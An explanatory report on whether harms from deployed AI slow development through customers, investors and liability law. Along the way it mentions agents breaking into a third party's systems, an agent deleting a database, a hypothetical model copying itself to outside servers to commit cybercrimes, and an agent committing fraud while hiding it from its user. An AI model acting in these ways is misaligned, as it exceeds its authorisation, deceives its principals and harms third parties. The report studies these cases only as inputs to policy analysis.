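# Can accidents and incidents from deployed AI slow the pace of development?

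## What is the claim that incidents slow AI development?

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google train artificial intelligence (AI) systems and sell access to them to businesses and the public. Some of these systems cause harm, as when a chatbot gives dangerous advice or a program with access to a firm's computers deletes records without being asked to. According to one argument in AI policy, such incidents slow AI development without government intervention, because customers leave, victims sue, and the company, its reputation damaged, takes longer over its next system. If that is right, governments need to do less about the pace of AI than many people suppose. If it is right only for some kinds of harm, governments need to know which ones.

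David Sacks, who chairs the US President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, recently made a blunt version of the argument. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called on AI companies to "pace the frontier", meaning to slow work on the most capable systems, and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, agreed. Sacks told them to go ahead, and said that doing so was already in their interest. In his post, reproduced in The Tribune's *Frontier AI slowdown debate intensifies as David Sacks urges voluntary action*, he told the two companies that they faced "massive product-liability exposure" if their products enabled a serious cyberattack, and that the market "already punishes" models that behave unpredictably. He gave no figures for either claim. He was also arguing against new regulation at the time, and CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*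 (2026) reports that he called the public fear of AI "a panic". His post is good evidence that influential people hold this view, but it does little to show that the view is true.

### Terms

An incident is an event in which an AI system causes or contributes to harm, or acts outside its authorisation. A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor of AI news that uses "incident" for harm that has occurred and "hazard" for harm that is merely plausible. One entry, OECD's *Studies Warn of Security and Transparency Risks in AI Agents* (2026), concerns agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks on their own with software tools. Only a minority of the agents studied came with any disclosure of safety practices, and the monitor classed the entry as a hazard because nobody had reported direct harm. A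 near miss is narrower than a hazard because it must be an event rather than a standing weakness. The definition of incident used here is wider than the OECD's because it includes an agent entering a computer without permission, even if it breaks nothing. Such an event can frighten customers but may leave nobody with damages to claim, so it tests only part of the argument.

Development means making more capable systems, deployment means making them available for use, and diffusion means their spread through the economy. Deployment and diffusion are easy to confuse, but a company can deploy a feature to hundreds of millions of people in an afternoon and find that hardly anyone uses it. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, give the example of ChatGPT's "thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer. Almost a year after release, fewer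 than 1% of users used them on any given day.

An incident acts as a brake if it delays development or deployment compared with what would have happened without it. Nobody can observe what would have happened, so every finding that an incident did or did not act as a brake is an inference, and some of these inferences are much better than others. For example, a company that postpones a release by a month after an accident might have been a month late anyway. An incident can also delay one stage without delaying the others. Hospitals may stop buying a diagnostic tool while its maker trains the next version on schedule.

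### From harm to delay

The claim is that incidents slow AI development through a series of steps. A deployed system causes harm, and someone notices the harm and traces it to the developer, meaning the company that trained the system rather than the business or person using it. The developer then faces consequences, which lead it to slow down. If any step after the harm fails, development continues at the same pace.

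Noticing a failure is often a difficult link in the chain. A tool for predicting sepsis, sold to hospitals by the medical-records company Epic, looked accurate in internal tests. In hospitals it missed two thirds of sepsis cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alerts. One of its inputs was whether a physician had already prescribed antibiotics, so in testing the tool had partly been inferring the diagnosis from the treatment. *AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) uses the case to show how hard it is to anticipate real conditions in testing. This long essay, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, contains the most careful version of the self-limiting argument. The case also shows how failures can go unnoticed, because a patient the tool missed looks very much like a patient whose doctors missed the disease unaided, and only someone who compares many cases can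 tell the difference.

The final link, from cost to delay, can fail even when all the others hold. A developer that has borne heavy costs from an accident may repair the fault and continue at the same speed, in which case the accident has changed the direction of the work but not its pace. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine a robot that is told to fetch paperclips from the store as quickly as possible and ignores traffic laws or tries to steal the paperclips. They write that such behaviour would lead to "immediate shutdown and redesign". The shutdown would stop that robot, but the redesign may not slow development.

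Sacks's post conflates slowing AI development with redirecting it. After the Hugging Face episode of July 2026, in which OpenAI's agents broke into a company that hosts AI models, he thought it "simply good business" for the leading developers to give up some raw power for reliability. That would change what the companies build, but it would count as slowing only if they would otherwise have reached that power sooner. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, raised both possibilities in the same Tribune report. He said Meta was rapidly raising the share of its effort that goes into alignment, the work of making systems do what people intend, and that shift is redirection. He also said that alignment could become "the gating factor for scaling", which would slow development if Meta really did hold back larger models until the alignment work caught up.

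Fixing the cause of an incident can even speed up the diffusion of AI. Narayanan and Kapoor regard the gap between what AI systems can do and what they do reliably as a major barrier to useful agents. If an embarrassing failure pushes a developer to close that gap, the work may delay one release, but customers who had been holding off may start buying.

### What "without formal rules" means

The claim is that incidents can slow AI development without formal rules, meaning licences, bans and orders from a regulator. The mechanism does include general tort law, under which people who suffer harm can sue whoever wrongfully caused it, and private contracts, such as a clause that lets a business customer claim its money back. In both cases a victim or customer starts the process after something has gone wrong, and the developer remains free to release the product and pay. Under formal rules, an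 official decides whether the product may be released or stay in use.

Sacks draws the line in roughly the same place. In his post, also printed in Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026), he objects to an approval process that "supersedes product liability". The libertarian writer Adam Thierer, whose position *Radical Optionality* summarises, argues for "permissionless innovation", with government confined to enforcing existing laws and encouraging voluntary standards. A less obvious case is the European Union's strict product liability rules, which take effect on 9 December, according to Constantin (2026) in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*. Under strict liability, the victim need not prove carelessness. These rules are legislation, but they belong with tort law, inside the mechanism, because they require companies to pay for harm and not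 to get permission before selling.

The forum post *Yes, AI research will be substantially curtailed if a lab causes a major disaster* makes a related but separate claim. It predicts that public anger would drive politicians to impose costs and restrictions on AI laboratories, much as they did on American nuclear power after the Three Mile Island reactor accident. That may well be true, but it is a prediction about what governments would do, so it gives no reason to conclude that governments can leave the matter alone.

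Some cases are borderline. A developer may slow down after an accident because it fears that a regulator will otherwise step in. This delay depends on the threat of regulation even though no rule exists yet, so a government that credibly promised never to regulate would lose the benefit. Such delays therefore support the claim less than they appear to.

### The decision to release

The chain can be written as a condition on a single choice. A developer has a system ready and can release it now or wait while it does more safety work. Some notation:

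- Δp is the reduction in the probability of an accident that the delay buys.
- d is the chance that someone detects the harm, if an accident happens.
- a is the chance that someone attributes the harm to the developer, given that someone has detected it.
- L is the loss the developer would then bear, from damages, departing customers and everything else.
- C is the profit the developer loses by waiting.

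For a developer that cares only about expected profit, delay pays if

Δp × d × a × L > C

Suppose, using invented figures, that waiting cuts the probability of an accident by 5 percentage points, the chance of detection is 0.8, the chance of attribution is 0.5, and the developer would lose $10 billion. The left-hand side is 0.05 × 0.8 × 0.5 × $10 billion, or $200 million. If the delay costs $500 million in profit, the developer releases without waiting. If detection and attribution were certain, the left-hand side would rise to $500 million, equal to the cost of the delay, and the developer would have no financial reason to prefer either course. In this example, uncertainty about whether anyone will notice the harm and trace it to the developer removes three fifths of the incentive to wait.

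The condition includes the developer's loss, L, but not the harm itself. L may be greater than the harm to victims if customers panic, or far smaller if the victims have no practical way to claim compensation.

The condition also shows how a past incident could slow development. Waiting before the next release can't recover money already lost, so unless the loss has left the company short of funds, an accident affects that release only by changing what the developer expects. If managers conclude from it that the next accident would cost $30 billion instead of $10 billion, the left-hand side rises from $200 million to $600 million, and a delay costing $500 million becomes worthwhile. By the same reasoning, an accident at one company could slow another that had no part in it, and an expensive accident would not slow anyone if nobody learned anything new from it.

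Suppose the developer could get the same 5 percentage points from a repair that costs $150 million in extra engineers and causes no delay. That is less than the $200 million the added safety is worth to the developer, so the repair is worthwhile where the delay was not. If detection and attribution are certain again, the delay just breaks even, while the repair comes out $350 million ahead. A delay therefore has to pass the test and also beat the cheapest other way of getting the same safety. Stronger pressure on developers will tend to lead to repairs first, and to delay only where safety takes time that money cannot replace. The claim probably depends most on how often that is the case for AI systems, which is an empirical question.

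The model is crude because it treats the choice as a single decision, assumes the developer is risk-neutral, and requires managers to quantify things that nobody knows well. C also depends heavily on what competitors do in the meantime. Still, most disputes about the claim are about the size of one of these five terms.

### Who holds the claim

*Radical Optionality* uses the label "let the market handle it" for the common view that competition in the AI industry will by itself reward safety and responsible development. Narayanan and Kapoor, both computer scientists at Princeton, offer a version that deserves more attention, since they explain why this should happen and admit where it might not.

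Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish four stages: researchers invent methods, companies turn them into products, people and firms adopt the products, and use spreads through society. They expect the last stages to take decades, and they think safety is a major reason in areas where mistakes have serious consequences. Organisations do not give a system consequential decisions until it has proved reliable on lesser ones. As an example, they cite American Medical Association figures showing that about 12% of doctors asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. They list malpractice liability, professional codes and medical device regulation among the things that restrain careless use, so some of the caution comes from formal rules.

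Narayanan and Kapoor come closest to the claim when they discuss control. They argue that firms will always be tempted to let AI systems carry out larger tasks from beginning to end, because human review is slow. But removing that review makes a system harder to follow and correct, which raises the risk of accidents. These risks, they write, "will act as a natural check against ceding too much control". They expect market forces to provide most of this check, because they think poorly controlled AI will make too many errors to be worth using.

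They argue that market forces will "in many cases" give companies an adequate incentive to prevent accidents, and that regulation should fill the gaps. They qualify the claim because companies in American meatpacking, mining and steamboats competed by neglecting safety. Those companies could do so because others bore the consequences and customers could not judge the danger for themselves. They cite driverless cars as a case where safety and commercial success went together, and social media as one where market forces were not enough.

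Narayanan and Kapoor mostly describe a check on deployment and diffusion. They hold that the risks of AI arise when people use it, so the speed of progress in methods is not directly relevant. Their argument is compatible with laboratories training more capable systems as fast as they can. The claim that incidents slow *development* also requires that reluctant customers or expensive accidents reduce the money or the motive for building the next system. Narayanan and Kapoor do not argue this, and their position does not depend on it.

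They also give three reasons why their optimism about accidents might be wrong. First, the competitive benefits of AI might be so great that companies race each other despite the usual restraints; in the notation above, C would far exceed everything on the left. They reply that such races differ between sectors and that sector-specific regulation can deal with them. Second, a careless company would eventually go out of business, but a sufficiently powerful one "might take down civilization with it". They imagine an agent that controls almost every consumer device and destroys data on a catastrophic scale. L cannot usefully exceed what the company has to lose, and the harm here would be far greater than that. They propose preventing such concentrations of power. Third, an obscure user of AI might lose control of an agent that escapes and copies itself, causing a catastrophe without any warning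 from the market. They treat this as a problem of misalignment, meaning AI that acts against the intentions of its developer or user, and they call catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk because its true probability may be zero.

In a later essay, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) point out that slow, cautious adoption offers no protection against deliberate misuse, because attackers do not have to wait for organisations to adopt AI. To counter misuse, they rely on strengthening society's defences.

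Marcus (2026), in *Liability, regulation, and AI’s new false dichotomy*, agrees that AI companies should pay for the damage they cause, but objects to Sacks and the investor Joe Lonsdale using this to argue against regulation. He thinks liability would achieve nothing without suitable rules.

The main opposing view is that the pressure from incidents is too weak to matter. According to *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026), the leading laboratories are in a race and will tolerate errors if that lets them move faster, especially because many people in them believe that safety depends on their reaching superintelligence first. A system that works well almost all the time would also pass every commercial test, even though a single failure could be catastrophic.

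## Do customers and investors punish a developer after an incident?

Whether customers punish a developer depends largely on who suffered the harm. Suppose a business would pay up to $1,000 a month for an AI coding agent that never broke anything. It expects the agent to cause about $50 of damage a month on average, so it will pay up to $950. Then it reads that the agent deleted another customer's database, raises its estimate of the damage to $300, and will pay no more than $700. The most the developer can charge this customer has fallen by $250 a month, although the agent has not harmed the customer and nobody has sued. If the agent had instead broken into the computers of a company that doesn't use it, customers who saw no threat to themselves would still pay up to $950.

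In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) reviews the economic theory and concludes that market pressure does more to prevent product accidents, which harm a company's own customers, than to prevent third-party harm, which falls on people who have no dealings with the company. In the simplest models, buyers subtract the harm they expect to suffer from the price they will pay, as in the example above, but they don't subtract harm to strangers. The legal economists Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell have argued on this basis that market forces can partly or wholly replace liability for product accidents. Trout works for an AI insurance company and favours compulsory insurance against AI catastrophes, so he has an interest in concluding that markets handle those badly, though most of the theory he draws on has nothing to do with AI.

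Trout also divides accidents by size, which gives four types. These are his AI examples:

| | Product accident | Third-party harm |
|---|---|---|
| Small and frequent | A user suffers minor harm after taking faulty advice from a model | A model reproduces someone else's copyrighted material |
| Large (over $100 million), infrequent and sudden | A coding agent introduces a bug into a customer's core platform, causing widespread shutdowns | A model still in testing copies itself to outside servers and commits several major cybercrimes before anyone stops it |

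Even after a product accident, customers punish the developer only if they can see the danger. A company whose platform goes down because of a coding agent will probably find out why and can cancel its contract, but someone who follows a chatbot's bad advice may never connect it with the harm that followed. Trout reports that the less buyers know about a product's safety, the further companies tend to fall short of the efficient level of care, at which one more dollar of precaution would prevent just one dollar of harm. Customers also need a good alternative to switch to. When rival products are close substitutes, companies can win customers by being safer, and may even spend too much on safety. Without close substitutes, a company behaves more like a monopolist and spends less on care.

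The table does not cover frequent disasters. Trout expects that if frontier AI caused them and engineers could not quickly find a remedy, activity in the industry would probably collapse and investment would slow greatly. This is close to the claim that incidents slow AI development, but Trout adds that frequent disasters have not yet begun.

Customers also have more reason to care about harm to strangers from AI than from many other products. Drivers learn nothing about the quality of petrol from an oil spill. But an AI developer sells much the same model to everyone, so a business that reads about an agent breaking into a stranger's computers may reasonably wonder what the agent would do in its own. The Hugging Face break-in of July 2026 harmed a third party, but it gave any business that had let OpenAI's agents into its systems reason to take notice. Third-party harm also matters to customers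 when the law makes them pay for it. A hospital that must compensate a patient injured by an AI tool will care about the tool's safety almost as if it were the victim.

### How an event study works

Customers rarely announce why they left, so researchers often look at share prices instead. When investors learn of an incident, they revise their estimate of the company's future profits, and the new estimate should allow for lost customers as well as fines and lawsuits. The standard method is an event study:

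1. Find the day on which the news became public and choose a window around it, often from the day before to the day after.
2. Take an earlier period and estimate how the share normally moves with the market. Muktadir-Al-Mukit and Ali (2025), in *The Dynamics of Stock Market Responses Following the Cyber-Attacks News*, use 250 trading days that end 50 days before the event, so that the two periods cannot overlap.
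3. Use this relationship to calculate the return the share would have had without the news.
4. Subtract that from the actual return. What remains is the abnormal return.
5. Add up the abnormal returns over the window, average them over all the incidents, and test whether the average differs from zero by more than chance would explain.

For one share on one day, the formula is

abnormal return = R − (α + β × M)

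Here R is the share's return and M is the market's return. Beta (β) is the percentage by which the share usually moves when the market moves by 1%, and alpha (α) is the share's usual return when the market does not move. Suppose beta is 1.2, alpha is zero, and the share falls 4% on a day when the market falls 1%. Without the news, the share would have returned 0 + 1.2 × (−1%) = −1.2%. The abnormal return is −4% − (−1.2%) = −2.8%. If the company was worth $100 billion, the news cost its shareholders $2.8 billion.

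An event study measures only how share prices react to news that investors didn't expect. If investors already expected a developer to have accidents of a certain kind, they were already paying less for its shares, and the price will hardly move when one happens. A small abnormal return may therefore mean that investors don't care about such accidents, or that the share price already reflected the risk.

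### Polluters, banks and fraudsters

The abnormal return reflects both legal penalties and lost business. To find the reputational loss, researchers subtract the penalties and other direct costs. If a company loses $1 billion in market value, and investors expect $300 million in fines and damages and $100 million in clean-up costs, the reputational loss is $600 million. This is the profit the company will lose because customers, suppliers and investors deal with it on worse terms.

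Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly (2005), in *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations*, applied this method to companies that broke environmental laws, where most of the victims are strangers to the company. According to a summary by the asset manager Mirova, they collected 478 violations from 1980 to 2000, measured abnormal returns over two days around the first press report, and compared them with the fines, which they could document for 148 of the violations. Share prices fell significantly, but by about as much as the legal penalties, so little or none of the loss could be attributed to reputation. Brady, Evans and Wehrly (2019), in *Reputational penalties for environmental violations*, repeated the analysis and confirmed the result. In more recent data, they found smaller falls in share prices and again no significant reputational penalty on average.

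Armour, Mayer and Polo (2017), in *Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets*, provide a more direct test because they compare harm to customers and investors with harm to third parties within one industry. They studied financial firms penalised by UK regulators, who announce each case only once, together with the full penalty, so earlier news does not blur the measurement. Reputational losses were nearly nine times the size of the fines, but they followed only misconduct that harmed customers or investors, not third parties. In the 2011 version of the paper, a fine for harming third parties had, if anything, a weakly positive effect on the share price. In a VoxEU column, they concluded that regulators should impose much greater penalties for wrongs against third parties, since the market adds no penalty of its own.

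In accounting fraud, investors themselves are the victims. *Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books* estimates the reputational loss at more than 7.5 times the legal penalty.

Together, these results are good evidence that it matters who the victim is, but weaker evidence about accidents, because they concern misconduct. A bank that cheats its customers has shown that it is dishonest, while a company with a faulty product may not have. A polluter's customers also have less reason to worry about their own purchases than an AI developer's customers do. The finding that companies lose almost no business when they harm strangers probably applies best to AI harms from which buyers learn nothing about the product, such as copying an artist's work.

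### The dispute over cyberattacks

There is more research on cyberattacks than on AI incidents. Both often involve software doing something its owner did not want, but a company hit by a cyberattack is usually a victim too, rather than the maker of the faulty software.

Muktadir-Al-Mukit and Ali studied 776 news reports of attacks on US-listed companies between 2012 and 2022. They found an average abnormal return of −0.15% on the day of the report and −0.30% over three days. They multiplied these by the companies' average value, $206 billion, to estimate losses of $309 million and $619 million per attack. The dollar figures look large because the average company was so valuable, and this method overstates the average loss if small companies fall by more in percentage terms than large ones.

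There is some reason to think they do. *Market Reactions to Material Cybersecurity Incidents* (Block, 2025) looked at 54 reports of serious cyber incidents that companies had to file with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. Shares fell by 3.07% on average between the day before the filing and five trading days after it. Companies worth less than $2 billion lost 7.49%, while larger ones gained 0.43%. Block did not adjust returns for market movements, as a proper event study would, so I would not put much weight on the overall average, but the gap between small and large companies is wide.

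Celeny, Maréchal and colleagues (2024), in *Prioritizing Investments in Cybersecurity*, studied 167 incidents at 73 North American companies over the same years. The companies' shares lost an average of 0.7% to 0.9% over three days, depending on the method, which is more than in the study of 776 reports. But they argue that this loss cannot be distinguished from zero, because the ordinary test finds an effect too easily. Share prices swing more than usual on days of bad news, so a margin of error based on quiet days is too narrow. Companies that suffer attacks also tend to be similar, and their shares move together, so their losses are not independent evidence.

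The correction for shares moving together divides the test statistic by

√(1 + (n − 1) × r)

where n is the number of companies and r is the average correlation between the parts of their returns that the model does not explain. Celeny and colleagues found an r of only 0.012. That looks negligible, but with 100 companies the divisor is already about 1.48. In one of their specifications, with an average loss of 0.78%, the statistic starts at −2.43, which would normally count as significant. It shrinks to −1.81 after the correction for correlation, and to −1.03 once they also allow for the extra volatility.

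The two papers therefore differ more in how certain the effect is than in how large it is. Muktadir-Al-Mukit and Ali's three-day result has a test statistic of −2.22, so corrections like these could make it statistically insignificant. A typical cyberattack probably costs a large listed company well under 1% of its value, and may cost it nothing.

An average can conceal larger losses from some types of incident. Celeny and colleagues found a significant loss of about 1.3% for data breaches, where customers are often among the victims. This fits the distinction between incidents that harm customers and those that harm strangers. However, they tested ten types of incident at a 10% significance threshold, so about one would be expected to appear significant by chance even if none had a real effect. Muktadir-Al-Mukit and Ali found that a company's first attack cost it more than later ones. If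 the same is true of AI, a developer's tenth similar incident will have little effect on its share price, because investors will have already adjusted their expectations.

### Share prices after AI incidents

There are few event studies of AI incidents. Durongkadej, Hu and Wang (2024), in *How artificial intelligence incidents affect banks and financial services firms?*, examined five US banks and financial services firms and reported an average short-term abnormal loss of 21.04%, more than twenty times the loss that Celeny and colleagues estimated for cyberattacks. With only five firms, one very large loss can account for most of the average. For example, if four firms lost 5% each, the fifth would need to lose about 85% to produce that average. Five firms are also too few to separate the effect of the AI incidents from the effect of other bad news at the same time.

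Durongkadej and colleagues also found that firms with AI incidents had a higher risk of bankruptcy and lower operating cash flow than other firms. The incidents may have caused this, but struggling firms may also be more likely to have incidents. The rest of the financial industry lost 0.13% over three days, a very small effect that may mean companies share a reputation. The 21% figure is not a reliable estimate of what an AI incident costs a developer, because the sample was too small and the companies in it used AI in finance rather than developing it.

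### What investors can know

Investors can react only to incidents they hear about and understand. US-listed companies' SEC filings must disclose material risks, meaning those a reasonable investor would probably consider important. In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) tested how well these filings match the harm AI systems cause. They collected 9,001 incidents from three public databases and 18,229 filings from 328 companies that had provided or deployed the systems involved. AI models sorted both into 24 types of risk, and human coders agreed closely with the models on samples.

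Filings from both before and after the event were available for 1,901 incidents. In half of these cases, the company did not disclose that type of risk either beforehand or in its next filing. The test is lenient, because a general sentence about AI errors counts as disclosure of a particular error. The companies themselves reported fewer than 2% of the incidents.

Filings covered the type of risk involved in 67% of system failures, such as errors and security weaknesses, but in only 2% of what Allmendinger and colleagues call social system harms, such as disinformation and damage to the press. In November 2024, for example, Google's Gemini chatbot told a student to die, and the filings of Google's parent company, Alphabet, disclosed that type of risk both before and after the event. In the same month, changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish media by 60–80%,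 but neither filing mentioned that type of risk.

Which companies had which incidents doesn't fully explain the difference. Allmendinger and colleagues randomly shuffled the types of risk among each company's incidents within a year. With random shuffling, companies would be expected to have disclosed the risk in advance for 54% of system failures and 29% of social system harms. They actually disclosed it for 62% and 1%.

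Allmendinger and colleagues observed what companies disclosed, not what incidents cost them. They lean toward concluding that harm to society costs companies nothing, but companies may also have kept quiet about expensive risks. Fraud is an intermediate case. Filings missed 42% of fraud incidents, many of which involved outsiders misusing a system, for example to run deepfake scam advertisements on Facebook. The victims bear the loss, which rarely reaches the company whose system the scammers used.

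The share of incidents missing from filings fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026, though almost none of that improvement concerned social system harms. More disclosure does not necessarily lead to bigger falls in share prices after incidents. Jiang and colleagues, cited by Allmendinger and colleagues, found that share prices react less when the company had already disclosed the risk. As with any event study, the smaller reaction could be because investors had already allowed for the risk.

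### From a lower share price to a slower developer

A fall in the share price shows that investors expect the incident to be costly, but not that the company slowed down. The fall takes no money from the company, and it affects the company's plans mainly if managers own shares, fear for their jobs, or need to sell new shares to pay for data centres. None of the event studies above measured whether a company postponed a product or cut its research.

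The size of the loss gives some idea of how much delay it could justify. Suppose managers expect the next accident to cost $619 million, the three-day figure from the study of 776 cyberattack reports, and a delay would reduce its probability by 5 percentage points. Even if someone were certain to notice the harm and trace it to the developer, the delay would be worth only 0.05 × $619 million, or about $31 million. A large developer could easily lose more than that by postponing a major release for a few weeks. But for a company worth $1 trillion, a 1% fall is $10 billion, and avoiding a 5% chance of it is worth $500 million. The value of a delay therefore depends heavily on whether the largest companies lose the same percentage as ordinary ones, and Block's results give some reason to doubt that they do.

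Privately held developers have no share price for researchers to study. Allmendinger and colleagues left these companies out, although their databases link OpenAI to more incidents than any SEC-registered company except Alphabet, and Anthropic also ranks near the top. Investors revalue a private company when it raises money or existing shareholders sell, which may be months after an incident, after plenty of other news. Researchers therefore have to look at funding terms and revenue, such as OpenAI's and Anthropic's in 2026. Revenue is the more direct evidence of what customers did, but researchers have no equivalent of the market return to subtract from it. If a developer's sales rise after an incident, they might still have risen faster without it.

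## Does the threat of being sued slow a developer down?

People who aren't a company's customers can't hurt it by taking their business elsewhere, but they can sue it. Liability, the legal duty to pay for harm one has caused, could therefore put pressure on a developer where customers and investors apply the least. That pressure could slow the developer down or only make it more careful, depending on what a victim has to prove.

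Under the negligence rule, a company pays for harm it causes only if it took less care than the courts require, a standard known as due care or reasonable care. Under strict liability, it pays however careful it was. Negligence is the usual rule. Courts keep strict liability mainly for especially dangerous activities, such as using explosives, according to *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell, 2005).

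### How carefully, and how much

*Strict Liability versus Negligence* (Shavell, 1980) distinguishes how carefully someone does something (the care level) from how much of it they do (the activity level). Under a negligence rule, a driver who takes due care owes nothing to the pedestrians he still hits, so he will take even trips he barely values, although every extra mile puts pedestrians at some risk. Under strict liability, he would have to pay for every accident. He would still drive carefully, but he would also skip trips worth less to him than the harm they might do.

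The same reasoning applies to a developer. Suppose, using invented figures, that a developer expects each release to cause $200 million of harm if it spends nothing on safety beforehand, $30 million if it spends $50 million, and $10 million if it spends $100 million. Spending plus harm is lowest with the middle option, at $80 million, so a well-informed court would set due care there. The developer would choose that option under either rule. Under strict liability, it pays for both safety and harm, so it minimizes the total. Under negligence, it spends the $50 million because meeting the standard of due care frees it from paying for the remaining $30 million of harm.

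The rules differ in how many releases they leave worth making. Here each further release in a year earns less than the one before, and all figures are in millions of dollars:

| Release | Profit before safety costs and damages | Net profit under negligence | Net profit under strict liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 400 | 350 | 320 |
| Second | 200 | 150 | 120 |
| Third | 100 | 50 | 20 |
| Fourth | 70 | 20 | −10 |
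| Fifth | 40 | −10 | −40 |

The developer makes four releases under negligence and three under strict liability. In general, it keeps adding releases until the profit from one more, b, falls to

b = x under negligence

b = x + p × h under strict liability

where x is the cost of due care, p is the chance of an accident despite that care, and h is the harm the accident would do.

Strict liability stops only the releases that would earn less than their safety costs and expected harm combined. If the fourth release had earned $90 million, the developer would have gone ahead with it under either rule and treated the damages as a cost of doing business. Gabriel Weil, a law professor who wants AI developers to pay for more of the harm they cause, makes a similar point in *The Case for AI Liability* (2025). He thinks the fear that strict liability would chill innovation is overstated because, if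 AI is as valuable as its supporters believe, companies will have strong reasons to invest in it even after paying for its risks. His argument also implies that strict liability might not slow the most profitable systems at all.

The choice between strict liability and negligence matters most when the victims are strangers rather than customers. Shavell showed that sales to informed customers settle at the right level under either rule, because those customers pay less for a dangerous product. The risk to strangers doesn't lower what customers will pay, so under negligence sales are too high.

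### Does pace count as care?

How fast a company builds and releases systems looks more like an activity level than a care level. If the driver of an SUV runs over a pedestrian, Weil writes, courts ask whether he was drunk, texting or speeding, but not whether the trip was worth the risk or whether he should have bought a lighter car. Weil expects courts to be just as narrow with AI, asking whether a developer used well-established safety techniques rather than whether it was reasonable to build that kind of system at all, given how little anyone knew about controlling it.

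Shavell suggests a practical reason for this narrowness. To judge an activity level, a court would have to determine how much of the activity was right for society and how much the defendant did, and both are hard. To rule that a developer released a model six months too early, a court would have to estimate the model's value to everyone who used it in those six months.

However, the inquiry can still bear on pace. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024), in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, imagine a company that releases a powerful system without carefully testing how people might misuse it, after which a criminal uses it to write a destructive computer worm. They think a court could plausibly find the company negligent. Testing takes time, so a duty to test would delay release a little.

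The threat of being sued may delay a release only briefly, because courts look to industry practice when they decide what care is reasonable. If every leading developer tests for two weeks, a developer that does the same will have a good defence, even if two months would have been much safer. Negligence law is therefore less able to slow a whole industry than a single developer that hurries more than its rivals.

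### The rules that apply to AI developers

In the United States, AI developers already owe a duty of reasonable care to everyone they foreseeably put at risk. Van der Merwe and colleagues found little if any case law on how this duty applies to companies that build general-purpose models. When a criminal misuses a model, for example, some courts may hold the developer responsible for failing to install safeguards, while others may rule that the crime breaks the chain of causation between the developer and the harm. Each state has its own tort law, so the answers could differ between states. Families who have sued over deaths they link to chatbots may obtain some of the first rulings.

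Courts could instead treat the development of advanced AI as abnormally dangerous and apply strict liability. Van der Merwe and colleagues think this is conceivable, but note that courts are reluctant to classify new activities this way and usually won't apply this doctrine to a manufacturer once a dangerous object has left its possession. The second limit would exclude most accidents that occur when customers use AI, though perhaps not those in a developer's own laboratory.

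According to Shavell (2018), courts also require that the activity be uncommon. He considers this a logical error, because an activity doesn't become less dangerous when more people take it up. Only a few companies train the most capable models, which would help a plaintiff argue that the activity is uncommon. But hundreds of millions of people use these models, and a court that looked at use rather than training might find the activity common.

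Victims can also try to sue under product liability law. Van der Merwe and colleagues describe this law as a mixture of stricter and more negligence-like standards that varies from state to state, though lawyers often call it strict. In 2024, American courts most often held that software is not a product unless it comes inside a physical one. Under the European Union's new strict product liability rules, victims will still have to show that the product was defective. If courts judge defects by comparing a product with a safer version of it, even this kind of strict liability will mostly change how companies design systems rather than how soon they build them.

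Weil helped to design a Rhode Island bill, Senate Bill 358, that would go further. In his example, a user tells an AI agent to start a profitable internet business. The agent decides that the easiest way is to send fraudulent emails and steal identities, and it hides this from the user. Under existing law, the victims would have to identify a specific precaution that the developer should have taken, and there may not be one. Under the bill, they could recover from the developer if the agent's conduct would be wrongful in a human and neither the user nor any company that had modified the model intended or could have foreseen it. The developer could no longer escape liability by showing that it had followed standard practice, so each further release would carry a cost that more care could not remove.

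### Harm larger than the company

Even strict liability deters too little when a company is judgment-proof, meaning it has too few assets to pay for the harm it might cause. Suppose a developer has $200 billion in assets and runs a 0.1% chance each year of causing $1 trillion in harm. The expected harm is $1 billion a year, so society would gain from any precaution that removed the risk for less than that. But the developer can lose at most its $200 billion. Its expected loss is 0.1% of that, or $200 million a year, and it has no financial reason to spend more than that on removing the risk. The other $800 million a year of expected harm falls on the victims.

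Doubling the harm to $2 trillion would not change the developer's calculation. For accidents large enough to bankrupt the company, liability gives the same incentive whether it would be a disaster for one city or for the whole world. Judges may weaken the incentive further. Van der Merwe and colleagues note that courts sometimes find ways to limit damages they regard as enormous or indeterminate.

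Trout describes a partial exception. A company that expects to go bankrupt after an accident is partly spending other people's money when it invests in preventing one, because that money would otherwise have gone to the victims. This makes precautions cheaper for the company, which in theory could even take too many. But the discount depends on how likely bankruptcy is, and at 0.1% a year it is too small to matter.

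How many AI developers are judgment-proof depends on the size of the accident. Trout used damages of $20 billion as a test, because he thinks that is about the most that commercial insurers could cover for one company. In mid-2025, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon each had net assets in the hundreds of billions and could have paid that much. Many start-ups could not, because most of their value lay in algorithms and brands, which creditors struggle to sell after a bankruptcy, and in employees, who can leave for a competitor.

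The problem occurs in practice in oil drilling. Small firms run many oil wells, often only one or a few each, and bankruptcy lets them avoid the cost of cleaning up contaminated groundwater, according to UCSD Economics' *Assistant Professor Judd Boomhower on Environmental Damage Regulation*. A 2001 Texas law required firms to buy private insurance for damage beyond their own assets. Insurers based premiums on each driller's safety record and ability to pay for a clean-up, according to the American Economic Association. Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, used state records to show that after the law took effect, small firms' environmental record improved substantially and they produced less oil and gas.

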